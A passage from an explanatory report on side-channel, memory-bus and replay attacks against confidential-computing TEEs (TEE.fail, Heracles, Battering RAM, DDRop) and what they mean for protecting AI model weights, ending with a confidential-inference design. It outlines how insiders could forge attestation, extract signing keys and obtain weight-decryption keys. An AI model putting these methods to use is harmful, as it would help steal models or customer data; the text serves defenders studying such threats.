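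An attacker who knows the victim's structure can also use the surrogate to choose which weights to target with bit flips. Between 93% and 99% of the weights that were critical in the surrogate were also critical in the victim. These shared weights made up only 12% to 64% of the victim's critical weights, but about ten flips can be enough to ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues did not flip any bits, and they note that doing so inside a TEE may be harder.

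### Language models and GPUs

The victim networks are much smaller than current language models. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and LLaMA-3 8B has more than 300 times as many. Dividing the task into yes-or-no decisions also becomes impractical for a language model, because it chooses each token from a vocabulary that in LLaMA-3 has about 128,000 entries. An attacker using one surrogate per token would need about 128,000 surrogates, each able to understand long passages of text. Yuan and colleagues used surrogates with only five to eight layers for most of their image tests and did not try a language model.

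HyperTheft also requires the network to run on the CPU. On a confidential GPU, most intermediate results stay in the GPU's own memory, which the host cannot read. Data crossing the PCIe link is encrypted non-deterministically, so it does not produce collisions. HyperTheft therefore mainly threatens owners of small models that run on CPUs, such as medical classifiers.

### CipherSteal and Heracles

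*CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), by the same team (Yuan, Liu and colleagues), uses the side channel to recover a network's inputs. The attack first turns the trace into a partial image, then fills in the missing details using knowledge of images of that type. In tests on 13 networks with images and videos, the success rate was over 90% in half of more than 100 settings. An attacker can also copy the model by training a new network on recovered training images. In the best cases, the copy agreed with the original on more than 98% of inputs.

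Other researchers have since made the side channel more powerful. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) exploits it using information about sparsity (many of the values in memory are zero). *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) recovers the values themselves rather than only detecting repetitions.

Heracles relies on the hypervisor's ability to move a CVM's pages. The encryption depends on the address, so the attacker cannot simply compare ciphertexts from different addresses. The attacker sends the CVM a guess at the secret data, for example in a network packet, and moves pages so that the processor encrypts the guess and the secret for the same address. If the ciphertexts match, the guess is correct. When only one byte of a 16-byte block is unknown, the attacker needs at most 256 guesses.

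Heracles recovered passwords, web cookies and a cryptographic key, but was not tried on weights. Recovering random data took 1.3 seconds per byte on average. At that speed, recovering the 140 GB of a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 5,000 years. Recovering the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights would take about 42 seconds, if the CVM copied the key in a way the attacker could interrupt. The ciphertext side channel is therefore a greater danger to a large model's key than to its weights.

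### Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5

AMD's solution for newer processors is ciphertext hiding. When the hypervisor reads a CVM's private memory, the processor returns a constant value (0xff, according to the Linux kernel documentation) instead of the ciphertext. The hypervisor can no longer see whether a write has changed the ciphertext, which stops a host-software insider from using HyperTheft, CipherSteal or Heracles. *Heracles* recommends that all cloud providers turn on ciphertext hiding.

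Ciphertext hiding is off by default, and the host's administrator has to enable it, so the owner should release the key to the weights only if the attestation evidence confirms that it is on. The *Heracles* team had a Zen 5 processor that listed the feature as supported, but its firmware returned an error when they tried to enable it. The Mior researchers later ran their attack with ciphertext hiding enabled, so working support had arrived by late 2026. *Heracles* cites a warning in AMD's specification that the feature may slow the machine considerably, but gives no measurements.

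Ciphertext hiding does not change the encryption, so an insider with physical access to the memory bus can still record ciphertext collisions. Intel TDX has the same limitation because it also hides the ciphertext only from software.

### Protecting models on older processors

Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers lack ciphertext hiding, so their users need software changes. In *SNPeek* (2026), a response to a toolkit for measuring side channels, AMD repeats its advice to write constant-time code. Following this advice would not stop HyperTheft, because matrix multiplication is already constant-time.

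AMD's 2022 guidance is more useful here because its methods change what the program writes to memory. One method, padding, stores 8 bytes of data next to an 8-byte counter or random number, so that every write produces a new ciphertext, but this doubles the memory the data takes up. Another method, masking, needs less space. The program XORs the data with a random value before each write and reverses this when it reads the data back. If it stores 0000 twice, using the masks 0110 and 1011, the processor encrypts 0110 the first time and 1011 the second. A neural network would need this protection only for its intermediate results, because the program writes the weights to memory just once.

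Yuan and colleagues suggest adding tiny random noise to the intermediate results instead. Repeated zeros would become slightly different numbers, and neural networks usually tolerate small errors. The idea is plausible, but they did not test how much it would slow a network or how much information would still leak.

These methods protect only the programs that use them. The *Heracles* paper points out that the operating system's kernel also handles secrets, such as keys and file contents. The kernel's memory is difficult to mask or pad because hardware devices require some of its data in a fixed format.

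The operator can also restrict the hypervisor's ability to move pages, using an option AMD added to the SEV-SNP specification in May 2025. According to *Heracles*, this would stop its attack without directly slowing the machine, but it would limit cloud companies, which move pages to free up and reorganise memory. The restriction would not stop HyperTheft, which only compares successive writes at one address. An owner who cannot modify the machine-learning library would be safer on a processor that hides the ciphertext from the host.

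## TEE.fail: reading the memory bus and forging proof of protection

Ciphertext hiding stops host software from reading encrypted memory, but the ciphertext still travels over exposed wires between the processor and its memory modules. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that records the ciphertext on those wires. The attacker must control the host's software and have physical access to the server. The researchers extracted a key on which Intel's attestation depends and used it to produce valid proof of protection for unprotected software.

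### A cheap tap on the memory bus

The TEE.fail interposer is passive. It passes the signals on the memory bus to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, without changing them. (Active interposers, such as the one in Battering RAM, also alter the signals.)

Defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used an interposer to record which addresses an SGX enclave accessed. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 from that work, but they built their own set-up for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser. Theirs was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

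*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls it a "three-minute attack". Both figures probably exclude building and testing the equipment, but a technician could plausibly find even 15 minutes during a repair.

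The attacker also needs control of the host because the interposer covers only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 channels with DDR5. Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through the channel they were recording. They forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and used page faults to pause the enclave at the right moments.

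### A dictionary with four entries

The group had already attacked older DDR4 memory with WireTap, which it disclosed a month earlier. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes how the attacker writes known values to memory and records the ciphertext of each to build a dictionary for recognising the same values later. This works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. WireTap used this kind of dictionary to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports, in under 45 minutes according to the Ritual employee's review.

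Keysight's article, dated 22 October, told readers that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. TEE.fail disproved that six days later.

The stolen keys are for ECDSA, a standard signature method. The signing program chooses a new secret number k for every signature. It processes k a few bits at a time, each time copying an entry from a lookup table into working memory. The table's contents are public, but which entry the program copies depends on k.

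Suppose the program takes two bits at a time, so that the table has four entries. Memory encryption depends on the address, so the attacker's dictionary has to describe the address that receives the copy:

| Two bits of k | Entry the program copies | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | 7C |
| 01 | B | 1F |
| 10 | C | A3 |
| 11 | D | 58 |

During one signature, the interposer records A3 and then 1F. The attacker looks these up and gets 10 and 01, so k is 1001 in binary, or 9.

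Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public number. "Mod n" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n. Let n be 13, h be 5, r be 4 and s be 8. The left side is 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 7. The right side, 5 + 4d, must also leave 7, and the only number from 0 to 12 that achieves this is d = 7, because 5 + 28 = 33.

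Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by observing only one signing operation, even though real keys have hundreds of bits. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the copied values still differ.

The dictionary method is much less useful against the weights themselves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as a way to read "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight two-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. The danger to a model therefore comes mainly from stolen keys.

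### The enclave that vouches for Intel's attestation

An Intel attestation report depends on a chain of signatures. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the chain for TDX:

1. Intel's quoting enclave creates an attestation key and uses it to sign reports about CVMs on that server.
2. A second SGX enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, vouches for the attestation key by signing it with the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
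3. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK.

TEE.fail extracts the PCK. With it, an attacker can certify an attestation key created outside a quoting enclave, then use that key to sign any SGX or TDX report. The software described in the report can run on any computer, even one without a TEE.

Chuang and colleagues took the PCK from a server that Intel's verification system rated "UpToDate", its highest status. According to the Ritual employee's review, they then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it was also rated "UpToDate". Requiring recent firmware helps against flaws such as EntrySign and Fabricked, but it does not stop this attack because the key comes from a machine with recent firmware.

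In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) names SGX and TDX as TEEs that hold the attestation key in main memory, where a bus attack can reach it. AMD's processors keep the key elsewhere. On a Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM, and ciphertext hiding did not prevent this. An attacker could use such a key to impersonate the CVM, but not to forge AMD's attestation.

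Other researchers have since extracted AMD's attestation secrets without physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, a Zen 3 processor, that runs the attacker's code on AMD's security processor and then exploits weak access control on the chip's fuses to read the secret from which its attestation keys are derived. Since that secret and the firmware versions determine each signing key, someone who has the secret should be able to compute the chip's key for fully updated firmware. A key broker's minimum firmware requirements would then no longer prove anything about that chip.

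### What the team attacked

Chuang and colleagues tested their attacks on systems that people use, although the review says the BuilderNet instance was not in production.

| Target | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BuilderNet | Uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, worth millions of dollars a month | A malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected |
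| dstack | Phala Network's software for running applications under TDX | Applications passed attestation while running without TDX |
| Two dstack applications with Nvidia GPUs | A notebook server and a front end for a language model | Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE |
| Secret | A blockchain that keeps contract data private with SGX | The team read a node's private key from the bus and obtained the network's master key |
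| OpenSSL on AMD Zen 5 | Creates signatures inside a CVM | The team extracted signing keys |

The attack defeats GPU attestation without breaking a GPU. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the attack, Nvidia's attestation reports do not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The attacker can therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside a forged TDX report. A user of the language model would believe that their conversation was inside a protected GPU while the operator read it unencrypted.

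In the attack on Secret, the team could have joined the network with a forged report, but chose to take the node's key directly. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would therefore not be enough, because any program in a TEE that handles a key in a recognisable way is a possible target.

### Sending the key to the attacker

An attacker who reads one server's memory bus gets only what is on that server, and only while the interposer is attached. A forged attestation report also lets the attacker obtain secrets that were never on the compromised machine.

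Suppose an insider controls the software of a cloud server that stores a model's encrypted weights. They can copy the file but not decrypt it. They buy a similar Intel server and extract its PCK at home. They then forge a report that contains the measurement the model's owner expects and the hash of a public key the insider has created. The owner's key broker checks the report and finds Intel's signature, a known-good measurement and recent firmware. It encrypts the weights' decryption key with the insider's public key and sends it to them. The insider can now decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

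Every step in this scenario follows from what Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, though they did not try it against a model owner. The insider never touches a machine in the data centre, so a key broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor gives an insider who controls only the host software nearly the same opportunity as one with physical access. The owner might notice an extra request in the broker's log, but nothing in the attestation report would look wrong.

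Keysight calls this a "break once, run everywhere" attack. Each server has its own key, so stealing one compromises only that server's identity. But the verifier can't tell which identities are compromised, so it has reason to doubt all of them. Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after someone discovers and reports the theft.

The key may also have leaked before the server arrived. On Intel's support forum, a user called Elod asked how to replace a stolen PCK, and whether physically auditing the machine and then locking it could ensure nobody had copied the key beforehand. Sakurai suggests that an organisation reset the server's SGX identity when installing it. A report forged with the old identity would then fail a check against a list that contains only the new one.

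### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel declined to assign WireTap a CVE, the standard identifier for a public vulnerability, because Johnson and colleagues had already described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. After TEE.fail, Intel and AMD kept physical attacks out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption, so affected processors will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. The affected Intel processors include fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

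Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs specifically to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Schneier goes further, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Schneier's statement is wrong about the current products, whose manufacturers exclude bus attacks in writing, but closer to correct for the original SGX. The 2019 paper on memory-bus attacks described a "standard Intel SGX threat model" in which only the processor package and the protected program were trusted and an attacker could tap the bus. Intel narrowed its promise when it brought SGX to large servers and removed the tree of counters. A customer who had learned about SGX earlier could easily have missed the change.

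In a comment under Schneier's article, Rob Stubbs defends the narrower promise. He argues that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer from physical attack, which would need the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a sealed device for storing keys. This is a fair engineering point, but it does not help a customer who bought a TEE to guard against the people who handle the server.

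### An employee in a guarded data centre

Large cloud companies protect their buildings well. The Ritual employee's review lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. The employee considers an interposer attack "loud" because colleagues may notice someone bringing in the equipment, installing it in a running system and retrieving the data.

These measures work best against strangers. A technician who replaces faulty memory has already passed the guards and has a good reason to open a server. But the technician would also need control of the host's software to carry out the attack. A cloud company can give that control to different staff, so that the attack requires two people to cooperate.

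Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would not attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This argument is persuasive for the company but much less so for its employees. An employee who has been bribed or threatened does not bear the company's losses, and a leading model's weights could be worth far more than a technician's salary.

The researchers' side of the dispute fits this technician's case better. Intel and AMD exclude what the technician would do from their threat models, so the owner of the weights has to rely on the technician's employer. That exclusion is reasonable only if the owner accepts the employer's guards and procedures as part of the protection. Even then, the owner needs to know that the machine requesting the key is inside the guarded building. Ordinary attestation does not show this, as *Narrowing the Gap between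 TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out three months before WireTap became public.

### New encryption and extra randomness

The most complete repair would be memory encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, as the first SGX processors did. This would make the dictionary useless, but it requires new chips, and Chuang and colleagues say that extending it to a terabyte of memory without losing the old guarantees needs more research. As of 2026, Sakurai does not consider it realistic to wait for such hardware.

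Software can provide partial protection in the meantime. A passage quoted in the comments under Schneier's article recommends storing counters beside the data, much like the padding AMD recommends against ciphertext side channels. The extra memory is acceptable for keys, but a model's owner can change only their own software, not the Intel-signed enclave that holds the PCK.

### Proving where a machine is

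Since the disclosure, some TEE users have tried to establish where a machine is or who controls it. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from the server's TPM security chip. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own buildings. The CVM supplies its TDX report and a signed statement from a virtual TPM on the same server. Both contain measurements of the CVM's start-up software, so if they disagree, they probably come from different machines.

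This is weaker when the person renting the server controls the hypervisor, because they could replace the virtual TPM. In this case, DCEA measures the host's software into the physical TPM, which releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if the measurements are correct. The CVM includes a hash of the corresponding public key in its report, which ties the report to the virtual TPM.

Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that DCEA prevents an attacker from combining evidence from different machines. However, the proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, and TEE.fail makes such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen PCK could try to write a TDX report that matches a genuine TPM statement from a rented cloud server. To rule this out, a verifier should also check the processor's identity.

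The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group with a similar name to the paper, keeps a registry that links processors to physical locations, and its members vote on additions. According to the Ritual employee's review, only the registry's first level was in operation, in which people visit a machine and confirm who controls it. Such visits take too much work for a large fleet, and the registry did not yet have a public interface for queries.

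### Lists of approved processors

A simpler method is to release keys only to particular processors. Every SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP machine has a unique identifier that a verifier can read from the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor scheme, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. The verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks for this certificate. In tests on TDX and SGX, this added about 5 milliseconds.

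A PCK stolen from the insider's home server would fail this check because Intel's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the processor it came from, and that processor is not on the list.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Cloud company, through its TPM certificates | Intel TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by inspection and vote | Those with a unique identifier | First level only |
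| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | First tools released |
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud company, with a signing key that AMD certifies for it | SEV-SNP | In AMD's firmware specification |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with its own certificates | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | Prototype; CCA only in emulation |

Sakurai works for Acompany, a confidential-computing company, and naturally emphasises TEE Anchor's advantages over the other schemes. For a model owner, using any of these schemes matters more than which one. Intel's has the advantage of manufacturer support. Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements* announced a tool that extracts the necessary identifiers from certificates and attestation reports.

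Lists of known machines are more practical for an AI developer than for a blockchain network meant to be open to anyone, because the developer rents or owns a definite set of servers and can ask the cloud company for their identifiers. The developer could also list the GPUs in each server, since every H100 has its own identity key, and then reject a report borrowed from a GPU elsewhere.

A list does not stop the technician in the guarded data centre, because if they extract the PCK of a listed server, they can forge reports with an approved identifier and use them from anywhere. Sakurai excludes this attacker and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. With the list, the only keys worth stealing are those of servers in buildings the owner has chosen, rather than those of every compatible server in the world. The list also lets the organisation withdraw a server's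 certificate as soon as it finds signs of tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD to revoke the key.

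## Battering RAM and DDRop: making the processor accept old data

TEE.fail only records what passes along the memory bus. An active interposer also changes what ends up in memory, which lets an attacker exploit the missing freshness guarantee in server TEEs. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed one such interposer, Battering RAM, which works on older DDR4 memory, in September 2025. A year later, KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which works on DDR5. Both attacks need an insider with physical access.

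### Replaying an old ciphertext

A replay attack returns an old ciphertext to the address where the processor originally stored it. Suppose a program in a CVM keeps a setting that controls whether engineers may export the model's weights:

| Event | Ciphertext in memory | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| The program stores "export allowed" | 5E | Export allowed |
| The attacker copies the ciphertext | 5E | Export allowed |
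| The program stores "export forbidden" | B2 | Export forbidden |
| The attacker puts the old ciphertext back | 5E | Export allowed |

The attacker does not decrypt anything, but has to know which address matters and when to make the copy.

An authentication code does not prevent this, because an attacker can restore the old code along with the old data. In simplified form, the processor computes

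tag = MAC(key, address, data)

where MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. To detect an old tag, the processor also has to include a version number v that increases with every write:

tag = MAC(key, address, v, data)

In the example, the old tag belongs to version 1, so the check fails if the processor has recorded version 2 as current. The version numbers must be stored where the attacker cannot reset them, which is why ensuring freshness has a high overhead.

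### Battering RAM

Battering RAM relies on aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory cell. The processor controls access by address, so an attacker who is allowed to use one address can reach data that is protected at the other.

An earlier attack, *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025), created aliases by reprogramming a small configuration chip on the memory module so that the module appeared larger than it was. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation, cost about $10 and needed access to the module only once. Because the false size was already there when the server started, trusted firmware could find the aliases by testing whether writing to one address changed the data at another. SGX and TDX had such a test, and AMD added one.

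Battering RAM passes the test because its board, which costs less than $50, forwards all signals unchanged while the server starts, so no aliases exist yet. According to Keysight, a microcontroller later holds some of the memory's address lines at a fixed value. For example, if the second bit of a four-bit address is stuck at zero, addresses 1101 and 1001 both lead to cell 1001.

The marker bit that SGX stores with each line of memory separates enclaves from ordinary software but not from each other. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware they could add to detect aliases between two protected addresses at runtime. They also state that all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. An attacker can therefore copy a victim enclave's ciphertext, wait until the host assigns the same address to the attacker's own enclave, and put the ciphertext back. The processor then decrypts it for the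 attacker.

Keysight reports that Battering RAM could read and write any SGX enclave's memory in plaintext. An attacker could therefore read the weights of a model running in an enclave directly from memory. Intel acknowledges that the attack can also expose SGX attestation keys, which would let the attacker forge attestation reports for other machines, as in TEE.fail.

SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so ciphertext from one is useless in another. On SEV-SNP, the attack instead falsified attestation, and AMD's new start-up test did not prevent it.

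Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory that rely on these TEEs, according to The Hacker News (2025). Servers with TDX use DDR5, so the board cannot attack them. The researchers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness. KU Leuven similarly said that the earlier fixes for BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

### Dropping writes on DDR5

In DDR4, some wires carry only address bits, so holding one at a fixed value changes the address and little else. DDR5 sends commands and addresses over the same wires in successive steps, so fixing a wire would also corrupt the commands, which makes the aliasing trick impractical.

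*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with error handling instead. DDR5 commands include a parity bit, which shows whether a bit has changed on the way. If the check fails, the memory module discards the command and sends an alert. The interposer causes a parity error during a write and blocks the alert. The module discards the write, so the old ciphertext stays in memory, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

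The effect is the same as in the table above, except that B2 never reaches memory, so the attacker doesn't need to put 5E back. Intel had considered a related threat years earlier. Johnson and colleagues write that the original SGX memory protection stopped an attack in which software changes a module's settings so that writes do not last.

The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 when the team built ten. This excludes labour and development, but the team has published the board designs and firmware, so an attacker could skip much of that development. The board runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely in software.

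This makes DDRop easier to hide than TEE.fail, which needs a logic analyser and a slower memory bus. A technician could install the interposer during a repair, and an administrator could use it weeks later. If a cloud company separates physical access from software control, two people would still have to cooperate, but they would not have to act at the same time.

### How a lost write gives control of a TDX server

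TDX encrypts a CVM's page tables with the CVM's own key and lets only the TDX Module edit them, so that the hypervisor cannot rearrange the CVM's memory. The attack exploits the moment when the module creates a new table:

1. The attacker starts a CVM and leaves chosen data, encrypted with that CVM's key, in the memory that will hold its next page table.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX Module to add the table. The module tries to clear the memory by writing empty entries.
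3. The interposer drops these writes, so the attacker's data remain.
4. The processor decrypts the data with the right key and treats them as genuine page-table entries.

The entries can point to any physical address. For example, if physical page 900 belongs to another customer's CVM, the attacker can map a page of their own CVM to it. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software, because it uses functions that the hypervisor normally needs to manage protected memory.

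They used this access to turn on debug mode in a victim CVM. The debug setting is in a control structure that TDX encrypts with the victim's key. As in Fabricked, each attempt to overwrite the setting has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, after which the hypervisor can copy the CVM's memory in clear text. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation looks unchanged. If the CVM is serving a model, the copied memory could include the weights.

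In the other demonstration, the attacker changed the launch measurement of their own CVM. The CVM's control structure uses the same encryption key as the rest of the CVM, so the attacker could write the value they wanted without guessing. The TDX Module then issued a valid report that gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. A key broker that relied on this report would send the attacker the key to the weights.

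### TDX's two integrity modes

These results depend partly on how the server's operator has configured TDX. The default mode, called logical integrity, uses an ownership bit to separate protected memory from ordinary memory. The bit does not identify the CVM that wrote the data, so an attacker's CVM can damage another CVM's data.

The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that if the code does not match, the processor either returns a fixed pattern or raises an error. Data that the attacker writes with one CVM's key fail this check when the processor reads them with another's. Changes that the attacker makes only to their own CVM pass, because the processor computes the code with the correct key. Old data still pass the check because the code contains no version number.

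| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a victim CVM's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Turning on a victim's debug mode | Shown | Prevented |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Works | Works |

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team demonstrated the first two results only in the default mode. After Battering RAM, Intel had recommended its stronger memory protection, available on some Xeon processors, as an additional defence. This protection is worth turning on because it stops an attacker from using the debug trick on a victim that has already received its key. But it does not stop an attacker from stealing a model's weights if the owner's key broker accepts the forged measurement. A list of approved processors does not help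 if the interposer is in a listed server.

DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe interference with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, but forged attestation only on TDX. The page-table attack does not transfer directly, because SEV-SNP leaves these tables to the hypervisor and checks each access against the reverse map table. Dropped writes still threaten SEV-SNP, because the reverse map table is itself in main memory and a CVM can still read outdated data without an error.

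SC Media reports that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD again place the attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access.

### The cost of freshness at a terabyte

Restoring the original SGX protection would close the gap, but manufacturers hesitate because it would take up so much memory. A server with 1 TB of memory has about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. An eight-byte counter for each block would take up 128 GB in total. Each further level of the tree is an eighth as large as the one below, so after eight levels in main memory, the remaining counters need only 8 KB on the chip. By this rough calculation, the tree takes up 146 GB, or about 14% of the server's memory, not counting authentication codes.

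Speed is the harder problem because, in the worst case, the processor has to fetch a counter from all eight levels before it can verify one block, so one memory read becomes nine. A cache for recently used counters avoids many of these fetches. Model weights would slow down less than data that software reads out of order, because a program usually reads weights in order and one fetch brings in the counters for eight neighbouring blocks.

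A tree for page tables alone might be a compromise with lower overhead. At eight bytes per 4 KB page, the page-table entries for 1 TB take up only 2 GB, so their tree would need five levels instead of eight. This could stop the DDRop attack on new page tables, but it would not stop an attacker from replaying a CVM's ordinary data, such as the export setting in the example. The CVM control structures would also need the same protection.

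Ensuring freshness takes much less overhead on a connection than in memory. Johnson and colleagues describe replay protection for the link between two Intel processors, even though the memory behind them has none. Messages on a link arrive in order, so each end only has to keep a running count, as on the encrypted PCIe connection to an H100. But a processor may read any memory block at any time, including one it wrote hours ago, so it has to track the latest version of each block.

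Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the overhead of freshness protection. In *Toleo*, Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024) say existing schemes protect only a few megabytes, and propose keeping the version numbers in a separate memory device with its own trusted logic. *SecScale* reports a design 10% faster than its closest competitor. *SecDDR* (2022) aims to lower the overhead by protecting the connection to the memory module. All three would require new hardware, and De Meulemeester and Wilke list Intel, AMD and Arm as having abandoned strong memory cryptography.

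### Start-up checks and soldered memory

Start-up checks are still useful because attackers can sometimes create aliases without physical access to the machine. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack that uses software to rewrite the configuration chip on consumer memory modules, which several manufacturers had left without write protection. After a reboot, an attacker with administrator rights could read data from protected enclaves in Windows. The Windows PCs in the attack did not check for aliases. The start-up tests in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP should detect this kind of alias, because it already exists when the server starts.

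A start-up test cannot detect a board that behaves normally until after the test. Trusted firmware could repeat the test while the server is running, but it could easily miss an attacker who switches the board on for only a few writes. Monitoring the memory's speed might have revealed earlier DDR5 interposers, which had to slow the bus, but DDRop runs at normal speed. The host's BIOS can't be relied on for these checks because the insider controls it. Someone could open the server and look for an added board, but they would have to repeat the inspection after every repair and might not recognize a modified memory module.

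Soldering the memory to the motherboard removes the socket where an interposer fits. An attacker would then have to cut or unsolder connections, which takes longer and is more likely to break the server. Memory inside the processor package, as on the H100, is even harder to reach. De Meulemeester and Wilke recommend highly integrated memory like this as an alternative to stronger cryptography, but note that it is inflexible and limited in size. A data centre could no longer replace one faulty module, and a package cannot easily hold the terabyte that a large server needs. Neither design stops software attacks such as *CacheWarp*.

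## The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for confidential inference: insiders who build and release

Even if manufacturers had fixed every flaw in the earlier cases and nobody could tap the memory bus, anyone who writes the code that runs in the TEE, approves its measurement or sets the rules for releasing the key might still expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers these steps as well as the hardware. It sketches a reference design and lists the main risks, but does not report on a running system.

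### Confidential data and confidential models

In this design, the model owner supplies the weights, the service provider runs the machines, and the data owner sends prompts and receives answers. A confidential-data service hides the prompts and answers from the model owner and the service provider. A confidential-model service hides the weights and architecture from the service provider and the data owner, so a developer can run its model in a cloud or on a customer's premises without handing it over.

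Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the other two as attackers. These assumptions account well for a dishonest cloud company, but not for a trusted-side insider, who acts with the model owner's authority.

The protection also begins only after training, when the owner normally encrypts the model. Unless training took place in a TEE, an unencrypted copy exists in the owner's storage. An insider who can reach that copy, or a careless backup of it, does not need to attack the inference service. The paper suggests destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training the model inside a TEE, but it does not cover how to design confidential training.

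### The loader and the accelerator

The program inside the TEE is a loader, which decrypts and runs the model but contains no details of it. One loader can serve many models and should rarely need to change. This helps against insiders, because reviewers can examine each change closely.

The paper describes two ways to include an accelerator, native support and bridging. Native support, where the accelerator has its own TEE, has two versions. In the stricter one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the server's processor forwards encrypted data. In the other, software in a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, as happens with the H100. The stricter version would expose the unencrypted weights to less code, giving an insider fewer places to hide a change.

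Bridging attaches an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the processor and blocks all other software from using the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that this does not fully protect the weights, because they travel to the accelerator unencrypted. If the hypervisor does the blocking, an insider who controls the hypervisor could turn the blocking off.

### Changing the code before attestation

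An engineer who wanted to steal the weights could change the loader's source code to leak them, or tamper with the build, which turns source code into the image that runs.

The control for source code is to let other parties read it. In the paper's "shared-source" arrangement, the model owner checks that the loader does not leak the weights, and the service provider checks that it does not leak customers' data. This is weak against an insider at the model owner, because the insider is one of the staff who carry out the check that protects the weights. Making the code open source adds outside readers, but they have little reason to look for leaks of someone else's weights.

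The paper's preferred build process is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces exactly the same image. One party publishes the image, and the others build their own and compare them with it. Suppose the correct image has the hash 8F, and an insider on the build server adds code that leaks data, changing the hash to 3C. The other parties still get 8F, so the mismatch exposes the tampering. If a reproducible build is impractical, analysts can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the program with its source, or the parties can adopt an image that an outside group has built and checked.

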